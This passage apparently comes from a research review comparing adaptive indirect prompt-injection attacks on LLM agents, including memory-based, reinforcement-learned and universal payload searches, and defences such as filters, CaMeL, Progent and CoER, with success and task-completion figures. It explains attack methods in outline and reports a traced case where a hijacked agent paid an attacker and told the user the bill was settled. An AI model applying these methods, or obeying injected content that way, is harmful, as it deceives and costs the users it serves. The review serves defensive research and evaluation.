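These figures do not establish that one informed query beats five adaptive ones. The comparison used adapted versions of RedAgent and IterInject, and the adapted IterInject was probably much weaker than the original. In the original, an attacker model rewrites the payload after every failure. According to the cost appendix, the adapted version filled in templates at test time without calling a model to write them. RedAgent was designed for jailbreaking and originally had a budget of at least 40 queries. Against GPT-5.4-mini on OpenClaw-IPI, it did worse than a static payload that was run once.

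The paper is also inconsistent about query budgets. Its text gives RedAgent and IterInject five queries per case, but according to the caption of the results table, the results are from the first iteration. The appendix lists two query budgets, one of which gives each method a single query in that iteration. If the caption applies to every row, neither attack could learn from the target.

Some of SAVOR's leads are also very small. Each result comes from a single run, with 200 test cases per defence on ASB and 60 on OpenClaw-IPI. SAVOR's 2.5-point lead against GPT-5.4-mini on OpenClaw-IPI is three more successes in 120 tests. Hou and colleagues say the narrowest margins should count as ties. The 60 cases also cover only three families of attack goal, each across 20 user tasks, so they are weak evidence about goals in general.

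ASB has more cases, but its tools are simulated and its released code repeats the payload in every tool result except the last. An agent that ignores the payload once may therefore see it again within the same run. OpenClaw-IPI inserts the payload only once, and SAVOR did about as well there, so this repetition can't explain all of SAVOR's success.

### What did the memory contribute?

Hou and colleagues credit strategy learning with SAVOR's gains over the static payload, which are 23.1 percentage points on ASB and 28.6 on OpenClaw-IPI. But SAVOR also has a language model that reads the user's request and writes a payload to suit it. The same model might have done well without any memory, and their ablations do not test this.

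SAVOR's success rate depended heavily on which model wrote the payloads. Using the same stored strategies against a DeepSeek target with the Delimiter defence, SAVOR succeeded in 84.5 per cent of ASB cases when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the payloads and 63.0 per cent when GPT-5.4-mini did. On OpenClaw-IPI, GPT-5.4-mini did better, at 88.3 per cent compared with 81.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 21.5-point gap on ASB is almost as large as the gain that Hou and colleagues attribute to learning.

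Other ablations do suggest that the content of the advice matters. On OpenClaw-IPI, advice from successes alone and advice from failures alone each reached 66.7 per cent, while advice from both reached 81.7 per cent, a difference of nine cases out of 60. On ASB, the three kinds of advice scored within five points of one another, and choosing the best kind for each cell did slightly better than using any one kind throughout.

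Rounds of learning after the second added little to SAVOR's success rate on the ASB training cases, which rose from 74.1 per cent in the second round to 75.9 per cent in the fifth. More than a fifth of the cases changed outcome each round, but new advice caused about as many failures as it fixed. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an attacker could gain most of the benefit from one large batch of old runs, without a long exchange with the target.

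### How unfamiliar was the target?

SAVOR's test cases use tools or goals that were absent from its training, but it probably learned from each of the three target models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, before attacking that same model. Hou and colleagues describe the target agents as matched and never report training on one model and testing on another. The results therefore do not support the abstract's description of a single encounter with an "unknown target agent".

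SAVOR also trained separately against each defence. To test transfer, Hou and colleagues took the memory learned under Delimiter, which marks off the user's request, and used it against Instructional Prevention, which tells the agent to disregard other instructions. On ASB, the transferred memory succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for a memory trained against Instructional Prevention itself. On OpenClaw-IPI, the figures were 68.3 and 83.3 per cent. The 68.3 per cent equals the best competing attack, although the paper claims that the transferred memory beat competing attacks on both benchmarks. Both defences work by changing the prompt, so the test does not show whether the memory would transfer to filters or system-level defences.

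SAVOR's attacker could also read the agent's reasoning in failed runs during training. At test time, it knew the user's exact request, which someone planting a review would normally have to guess. AutoDojo's attacker gets more feedback but doesn't know the request, so neither threat model is stricter in every respect.

SAVOR needs far more than one query if the count includes preparation. Training on ASB takes 1,600 runs, and validation adds up to 600 more because SAVOR tests three candidates on 200 cases. An attacker that uses five queries per case and no training would need fewer queries in total for fewer than 550 cases. Beyond that, SAVOR would need fewer because it can keep reusing the memory. The attacker needs little computing power of its own. The local part of a training round on ASB took about 25 minutes on two consumer GPUs, excluding validation and the target runs, and writing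 each test payload cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

### Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also store what it learns in the weights of an attacker model. During training, the model writes payloads, the target runs them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that succeed. Once trained, it can write a payload for a new case without further search.

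RLHammer and PISmith both train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker model writes a group of payloads for the same case, each payload receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and training favours those that did better than the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and sd(*r*) its standard deviation. If the reward is only 1 for success and 0 for failure, a group in which every payload fails teaches the model nothing. With a success rate of 1 per cent, this happens to 72 per cent of groups of 32. AutoInject, from *Learning to Inject* (Xin Chen, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, 2026), trains a small model to write suffixes and has a way around this problem. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the method compares each candidate with the best one so far, which gives a graded reward even when both attacks fail.

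This kind of training uses many target queries. RLHammer's published schedule has 20 passes through the training data with 32 payloads per prompt in each pass, or 640 per prompt. PISmith pairs seven attacker goals with 40 user tasks and trains for ten passes, with 16 payloads per pair in each pass. If each payload takes one run, that is 44,800 target queries.

Ma and colleagues' matched comparison gave each attack at most 2,334 runs across all three AgentDojo settings, about a nineteenth of PISmith's usual budget. This allowed 96 runs per banking goal, enough for only three of RLHammer's groups. Unsurprisingly, PISmith and RLHammer both did better on their published schedules.

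PISmith's published schedule trains only on AgentDojo's office tasks, but it still improved on the banking, Slack and travel tasks used in the test, so it must have learned something that carried over to other kinds of work. AutoDojo did better against eight defences with far fewer runs, since it used them on the test goals themselves. Part of that lead may also come from its attacker model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, which is much more capable than the 4-billion-parameter model that PISmith trains.

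In Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained on other targets did well on its first attempt against an undefended Qwen model. This suggests that an attacker can do much of its learning on other agents, at least when the new target is fairly easy to attack.

### Payloads that work across tasks

An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask needs a payload that works with many requests. Hofer and colleagues call such payloads task-universal. They adapted TAP and GCG to generate a reusable prefix and suffix that can be placed around any attacker goal, and scored each candidate on 18 training pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. The pairs came from AgentDojo's office, banking and Slack settings, and the travel setting was used only for testing.

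Universal payloads did about as well as payloads written for a single case:

| Attack with GPT-5 as the attacker model | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | GPT-5 pairs broken by at least one of four searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, one payload per case | 44.6% | 4.5% | About 14% |
| TAP, universal payload | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30.0% |

Against GPT-5, the universal payloads succeeded on twice as many pairs but worked less reliably on each. Some test pairs contain tasks from training, so the averages partly measure performance on familiar cases. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's success rate fell only slightly in the unseen travel setting. On GPT-5, the universal payloads also worked on new combinations of tasks within the three training settings but never in travel, so they had adapted to the kind of application but not to particular requests.

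The attacker model mattered much more here than in the search for single-case payloads. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate fell from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent against Qwen3-4B, and from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent against GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the weaker model found solutions that were too narrow to work in other cases.

A universal search takes about 2.4 hours, compared with 0.6 hours for a single case, but the attacker has to run it only once. Separate searches for all 80 test pairs would take about 48 hours. The universal search also needs more queries beforehand, because the attacker does not know the user's request and has to test each candidate payload on 18 training pairs. Testing 100 candidates takes about 1,800 target runs.

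An attacker who gets only one run per agent can still have many chances with a universal payload, because many agents may read the same public page. If 1,000 agents read a payload that works 4.7 per cent of the time, it will succeed 47 times on average. If the attacker can count those successes, they can replace the payload and compare the counts, which gives them a slow and noisy version of AutoDojo's feedback.

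### Does a payload transfer between models?

The cheapest copy to practise on is a small open model on the attacker's own computer. Hofer and colleagues tested how far this gets an attacker by taking GCG strings that worked on Qwen3-4B and running them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and kept only strings that had succeeded at least once on the original model:

| Target model | Strings for a single case | Universal strings |
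|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings kept a good part of their effect on much larger models from the same family, but almost none on models from other companies. Within the Qwen family, universal strings transferred better than single-case strings, even though they were weaker on the original model. A string that has to work on many tasks probably depends less on the quirks of any one input.

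These results apply to GCG's mostly meaningless strings, which exploit details of how one model processes text, and readable payloads could transfer differently. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, readable attacks usually transferred from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro but rarely in the other direction. An attacker might therefore get better results by practising on a model that is harder to attack than the target, which rules out the cheapest stand-ins.

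*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in attacking agents. Hofer and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence that agents from every model family remain vulnerable, but that attacks are hard to transfer between open and frontier models.

Public contests also let an attacker benefit from other people's queries. *IterInject* takes its disguises from 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues derived from public submissions, with some additions for each benchmark. The people who first found the strategies had watched many agents succeed or fail. In the ablation, a single run with such a disguise did better than a plain instruction, even though the attacker had learned nothing from the target.

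### Where the feedback went

All of these methods need some feedback. SAVOR gets it from training and validation runs, RLHammer and PISmith from tens or hundreds of payloads per prompt, and universal TAP from a sample of tasks. Even a copied payload usually works because someone else tested it. Hou and colleagues report evidence that an attacker can finish collecting this feedback before reaching the case it wants to attack. Their evidence covers new tools and new goals well enough to make the claim plausible, although the comparison with five-query attacks is weak.

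The stronger claim that the feedback can come from a different agent has less support. Climbing the Hill's first-attempt result and the Qwen transfers support it, but Qwen strings failed on GPT-5 and Claude. Even if the claim is true, an attacker has very little to transfer against the most resistant targets. Against the Claude model that Damianakis and Psounis tested, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner barely beat the fixed seed, even though both had learned in advance and could make repeated attempts.

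## What does the need for feedback mean for defence?

An operator can defend against attacks that learn from repeated queries by making useful queries harder to get, or by restricting what the agent may do so that extra queries don't help the attacker. Limiting queries lowers the attacker's chance of success. If a payload works 1 per cent of the time, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent queries, but only a 10 per cent chance in ten. Extra queries don't improve the attacker's chances if a rule blocks the attacker's tool call whatever the payload contains.

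### Limiting queries and feedback

Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks suggest how much a cap on attempts could achieve. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred, according to the figures quoted by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Cutting the attacker from a hundred attempts to ten would roughly halve the success rate, and only a limit close to one would make success rare.

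Rate limits are hard to apply to indirect injection because services usually count requests by account. That makes sense for a chatbot, where the attacker types the prompts, but the requests that trigger an indirect injection come from honest users. A payload on a public page may run on a hundred agents, each with a different owner, without any owner exceeding a limit.

The operator could also look for queries that resemble one another. From 2019, researchers defended image classifiers with "stateful detection", which keeps a record of recent queries and flags clusters of similar images, but later attacks evaded it. For agents, the operator would have to compare the text that many customers' agents retrieve. This might reveal AutoDojo's search, which often changes one element of a payload at a time. AutoPI's pass through its taxonomy would be harder to recognise because each payload uses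 a different sub-technique.

A third measure is to make failures less informative. When an agent says that it has found an injection, the attacker learns that the payload reached it. IterInject relies on such wording to tell "detected" from "ignored". An agent that carried on without comment would remove that distinction, but the user would also lose the warning.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, measured how much less often an attack succeeds when the attacker gets less feedback. They trained an attacker model to inject several times within one run, froze it, and tested it against an undefended Qwen3.5-9B on 1,187 cases, with at most three injections each. With full feedback, the attack succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time. When the attacker saw neither the agent's actions nor its own earlier attempts, success fell to 29.6 per cent. A single injection succeeded 28.6 per cent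 of the time, so the second and third injections added little without feedback.

However, a defender can't make attackers forget their own payloads. Hiding only the agent's latest behaviour is closer to what a defender could do, and it lowered success only to 36.8 per cent. That drop may overstate the benefit of hiding feedback, because this attacker had learned during training to use it. AutoDojo needs only its count of successes, and a defender can't stop an attacker from seeing that a payment has arrived.

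Fast patching, such as retraining a filter on payloads it has caught, disables payloads already in circulation and makes the attacker search again. But Ma and colleagues point out that AutoDojo would run the same loop against the retrained filter. They doubt that any defence that judges content can prevail, since the attacker can always adapt to the latest version.

Rate limits, query logs and uninformative refusals do not hinder an attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent, because the operator's service receives only the finished payload. A patch makes the copy out of date, but the attacker can install the patch too if the software is public. If the copy relies on a hosted model, the company that runs the model could still notice the repeated queries, so limits set by that company may be more effective than limits set by the operator of a single agent.

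### Limiting what the agent may do

Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, with the share of user tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Defence | Class | Static attack | AutoDojo | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
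| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The two prompt-level defences were weak against both the static and adaptive attacks. Three of the filters looked strong against the static payload but were much weaker once the attacker adapted. PIGuard and ProtectAI delete sentences from tool results, including text the agent needs. With PIGuard, the agent completed 25 of the 57 user tasks, compared with 38 without a defence. With DataFilter, an LLM that rewrites tool results to remove injected instructions, the agent completed only one fewer task than without a defence,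 but the filter let through a third of the adaptive attacks.

A stronger model doesn't solve this problem. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. PIGuard also reduced completed tasks from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent.

The four system-level defences differ in how much they leave to a language model. DRIFT has an LLM plan the agent's tool calls and judge each step against the plan. In Progent, an LLM writes a list of permitted calls and can revise it during the run, while fixed rules enforce the list. ROPE traces the source of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if that source is untrusted. In CaMeL, one LLM writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second LLM reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. Fixed policies check the origin of every argument.

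Rewriting the payload helped against DRIFT, where it can influence the LLM that judges each step. One of the earlier attacks did better, so 6.4 per cent is not an upper limit on success against DRIFT. Rewriting did not help against ROPE and CaMeL on this model, as expected if their rules ignore wording. Ma and colleagues say that both resist rewording as long as their policies are correct. The policies can still have gaps. AutoDojo never succeeded against ROPE in the banking cases, but it succeeded in 11.4 per cent of the Slack cases.

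The drops in task completion in the last column are rough, because each task is worth nearly two percentage points. Progent's apparent drop is two tasks, which could be chance. Its drop was much larger on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark of open-ended coding, shopping and everyday tasks. With no attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of user tasks there without a defence, 43.3 per cent with ROPE, 18.3 per cent with DRIFT and 6.7 per cent with Progent. AutoDojo succeeded in 12.7 per cent of attacks against Progent, which is higher than the 6.7 per cent of user tasks completed with no attack.

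How much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes depends heavily on the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) cites a result in which the agent completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. Narisetty and colleagues list OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the agent in that comparison. CaMeL requires the model to write a whole program in advance, which is probably much harder for GPT-4o-mini.

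*IterInject* includes a smaller test of defences, on 510 AgentDojo cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attack success rates in *IterInject* were as follows:

| Defence | Static payload | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 15.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 12.7% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Injection detector | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
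| Tool filter | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The tool filter selects the tools the task needs before the agent reads any untrusted text. It stopped all but two attacks of each kind, and the choice of attack made no difference. It can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task already requires, such as the payment tool when the user wants to pay a bill.

IterInject's lead over the static payload shrank from 15 points without a defence to less than four with one. The paper describes the test as checking whether optimised payloads remain effective once a defence is on, which suggests that the search ran on the undefended agent. A search against each defence might have done better, so the smaller lead does not show that feedback is useless against these defences.

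### Has anyone attacked these limits properly?

Researchers have tested most system-level defences mainly against static attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters also looked strong until attackers adapted. They call system-level defences "out-of-band" because the checks run outside the text stream that the attacker can write to. In June 2026, they tested one such defence, Progent, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole study three times.

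One adaptive attack targets the LLM that writes Progent's list of permitted calls. In the payload, the attacker presents the action they want as a routine step that already has approval, hoping the LLM will add it to the list.

| Setting | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
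| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was weak. It was a single handwritten template that did not change in response to results, and it was adaptive only in that it was written with knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording used against Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. The office setting doesn't test Progent, because the agent ignored the payload there even without a defence. In the run they examined, the user had only asked for information.

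The protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The study has not been peer reviewed. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on this approach, but they are frank about the limits of their evidence.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation between untrusted text and tools to try to recover the lost tasks. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot act. At each step it writes a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, which a detector screens before it reaches the Safe Agent. The Safe Agent can act, but sees only the hints and never the untrusted text itself. The assumption is that a short text is unlikely to both pass the detector and take over a strong model.

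On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair completed 62.9 per cent of user tasks, an ordinary agent 61.9 per cent and CaMeL 30.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues had cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three, which they say accounts for about four points of its loss. Static attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against the pair and 41.5 per cent against the ordinary agent.

They also ran an adaptive attack on 232 software repairs with GPT-5.2. PAIR searched for a harmful hint in twenty runs of 100 iterations. A payload in the bug report then instructed the Explore Agent to pass the hint on, which it always did. The Safe Agent never obeyed when tested on a single step, but it carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 full repairs (4.7 per cent). The search had used feedback only from single steps, because full repairs cost too much. An attacker who could learn from full repairs might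 succeed more often.

System-level defences also fail to prevent some harms. Narisetty and colleagues note that a rule about tool calls can't stop a misleading summary that the user then believes. CaMeL's developers have shown that data can leak through side channels, for example when an attacker triggers an error whose occurrence reveals a secret.

### Why vague requests remain exposed

A limit on the agent's actions needs a standard for what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content:

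- A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one given in the request.
- A param-open request names the action but leaves details to be read elsewhere, such as paying the bill in a named file.
- An action-open request leaves the action itself to the content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rates were:

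| Defence | Action-open | Param-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| ProtectAI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Filters look for text that reads like an instruction. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the attacker doesn't need to add an instruction. False payment details are enough, and they are the kind of data the task requires. In a case that Ma and colleagues traced, PIGuard removed the main part of the static payload but passed AutoDojo's version unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled. With an action-open request, the attacker can supply the task as well as its details.

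The system-level defences avoided this pattern partly by leaving some of the user's tasks undone. For many action-open requests, DRIFT and Progent permit only tools that read data, so the attacker can't change anything. But if the user's to-do list includes sending a message, the agent can't send it. ROPE's rule has a similar drawback, since a legitimate bill in a file is also untrusted content. Any exception that allows payment to the legitimate payee may also allow payment to the attacker's account.

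The usual solution is to ask the user to approve doubtful actions. Narisetty and colleagues object that this gives the attacker a person to deceive, and that people who see many such requests stop reading them. They consider tasks in which untrusted content must decide the action to be the deepest open problem. A better text filter can't solve it, and hiding failures from the attacker doesn't help if the first payload already looks like part of the task.

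The figures for action-open requests come from only 24 attack cases built on four user tasks, three of them in Slack. AgentDyn has twelve such tasks, but its results are less consistent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.6 per cent of action-open cases, 65.5 per cent of param-open cases and 23.6 per cent of fully specified ones. In AgentDyn's everyday tasks, all three types were about equally vulnerable, perhaps because the agent took similar steps whatever the user had asked. The evidence that fully specified requests are safer is stronger than the evidence for how the other two types rank.

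### Training against an attacker that adapts

An operator who needs the agent to act on untrusted content can try to make the model itself more resistant. CoER (Co-Evolution and Refinement), which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a defender against an attacker that improves alongside it. Both models start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject at several points in one run, and before each new payload it sees the agent's visible actions but not its hidden reasoning.

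Training has three stages. In the first, the attacker studies 3,995 successful attacks produced by stronger models, because an attacker that always fails has nothing to learn from. In the second, attacker and defender train together by reinforcement learning. About half of the attacked runs pair a current model with an earlier version of its opponent, so that the defender keeps facing old attacks and the attacker meets a variety of defenders. The defender's reward at the end of each run is

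$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{attack failed, user's task done} \\ -0.2 & \text{attack failed, user's task not done} \\ -1 & \text{attack succeeded} \end{cases}$$

An agent that refused everything would average −0.2, so the defender has to complete tasks as well as resist attacks. In the third stage, two stronger models carry out training tasks against the trained attackers. The system keeps 5,760 runs in which the stronger model finished the task safely, most of them under attack, and fine-tunes the defender to imitate them.

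On the 1,187 adaptive cases, attack success fell from 41.3 to 0.2 per cent. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6 to 76.2 per cent, with no loss on tasks without an attack. Joint training alone reduced attack success only to 25.8 per cent, and imitation did the rest. A separate experiment varied the defender's starting point and the attacks used to collect the demonstrations:

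| Defender before imitation | Attacks during the demonstrations | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Fixed templates | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Original model | Trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Jointly trained model | Fixed templates | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Jointly trained model | Trained attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% |

Both components helped. Demonstrations collected under trained attackers gave the original model most of the improvement, even though it had never trained against an adapting opponent itself.

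The attacker in these tests came from CoER's own training, however, and the demonstrations came from runs against its close relatives. An untrained GPT-5.4 also held this attacker to 0.8 per cent, perhaps because GPT-5.4 is a more resistant model or because the attacker had specialised in Qwen. The results against other attacks give a better idea of how far the defence carries over:

| Test | Attacker | Original model | After joint training | Full CoER |
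|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main adaptive test | CoER's own | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| AgentLAB | GPT-5.4, with at most one rewrite | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| AgentDojo | Static | 13.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| AgentDyn | Static | 31.8% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| InjecAgent, stronger payloads | Static | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

The gain holds only partly against an outside attacker. On AgentLAB, CoER cut attack success by more than half and doubled the share of tasks completed safely, from 37.8 to 77.1 per cent. But one attack in seven still succeeded with at most one rewrite. The imitation stage stopped almost all the remaining successful attacks in the main test, but here it lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. This suggests much of what the defender learned in that stage was specific to the attackers it had seen. AgentLAB also has different attacker goals and spreads its attacks over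 several steps, so the new attacker may not explain the whole gap.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the finished defender, and its success rate never exceeded 0.6 per cent. That attacker started from an earlier CoER attacker that succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time, so it had very few successes to learn from. The result is weak evidence of how an attacker built on a different model would perform.

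The defence adds no model calls when the agent runs, but training it takes many GPUs. Joint training used 56, and each of the two fine-tuning stages used 16. The paper does not report the total computing time or the cost of the demonstrations. Performance on some tasks also fell. In AgentDojo's banking setting, the agent completed 11 tasks when not under attack, down from 15 (68.8 per cent, down from 93.8), and the static attack still succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time.

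### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first report how attack success changes with the number of queries to the target. In a separate test of CoER on the same 1,187 adaptive cases, four attackers from its training each made two attempts per case. The share of cases in which an attack had succeeded rose from 0.25 per cent after one attempt to 4.97 per cent after eight, a twentyfold difference that a single figure would not show. The query count should include queries made during training or to a copy of the agent, since a one-query attack learns from these.

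The evaluation should also say what the attacker saw after each query. The studies in this section all describe their attacks as adaptive, but the attackers had very different information:

| Study | Queries behind each attack | Feedback | Second runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Six payloads, each run on every user task for the source | Number of successes | Evident only for DRIFT and Progent |
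| Narisetty and colleagues | None, one fixed template | None | Whole study run three times |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 iterations per search, on single steps | Agent's reply, detector's verdict and reason for failure | Five for each winning case |
| Zhang and colleagues | One to eight attempts per case, after long training | Agent's visible actions and earlier payloads | Main test run three times |

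Successful payloads need to be rerun to rule out luck. Hu and colleagues ran their 11 successful cases five more times each, and none of the 55 runs succeeded. They conclude that the original successes were random. That seems right, but it does not make the attack harmless. Zero successes in 55 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent, a range that includes the 4.7 per cent they first observed.

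Researchers should report lost utility next to every attack success rate, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe. In Hu and colleagues' software tests, a strictly separated agent that received no hints let no attack through but repaired none of the bugs. Utility should be measured without an attack, on tasks that suit the defence badly as well as those that suit it well. Results by type of request would show whether a defence copes with vague instructions or was simply tested on few of them. Narisetty and colleagues would also count how often a defence asks the user for approval. Without that number, a defence could score well on both safety and completed tasks by handing every difficult decision to a person who has stopped reading the requests.
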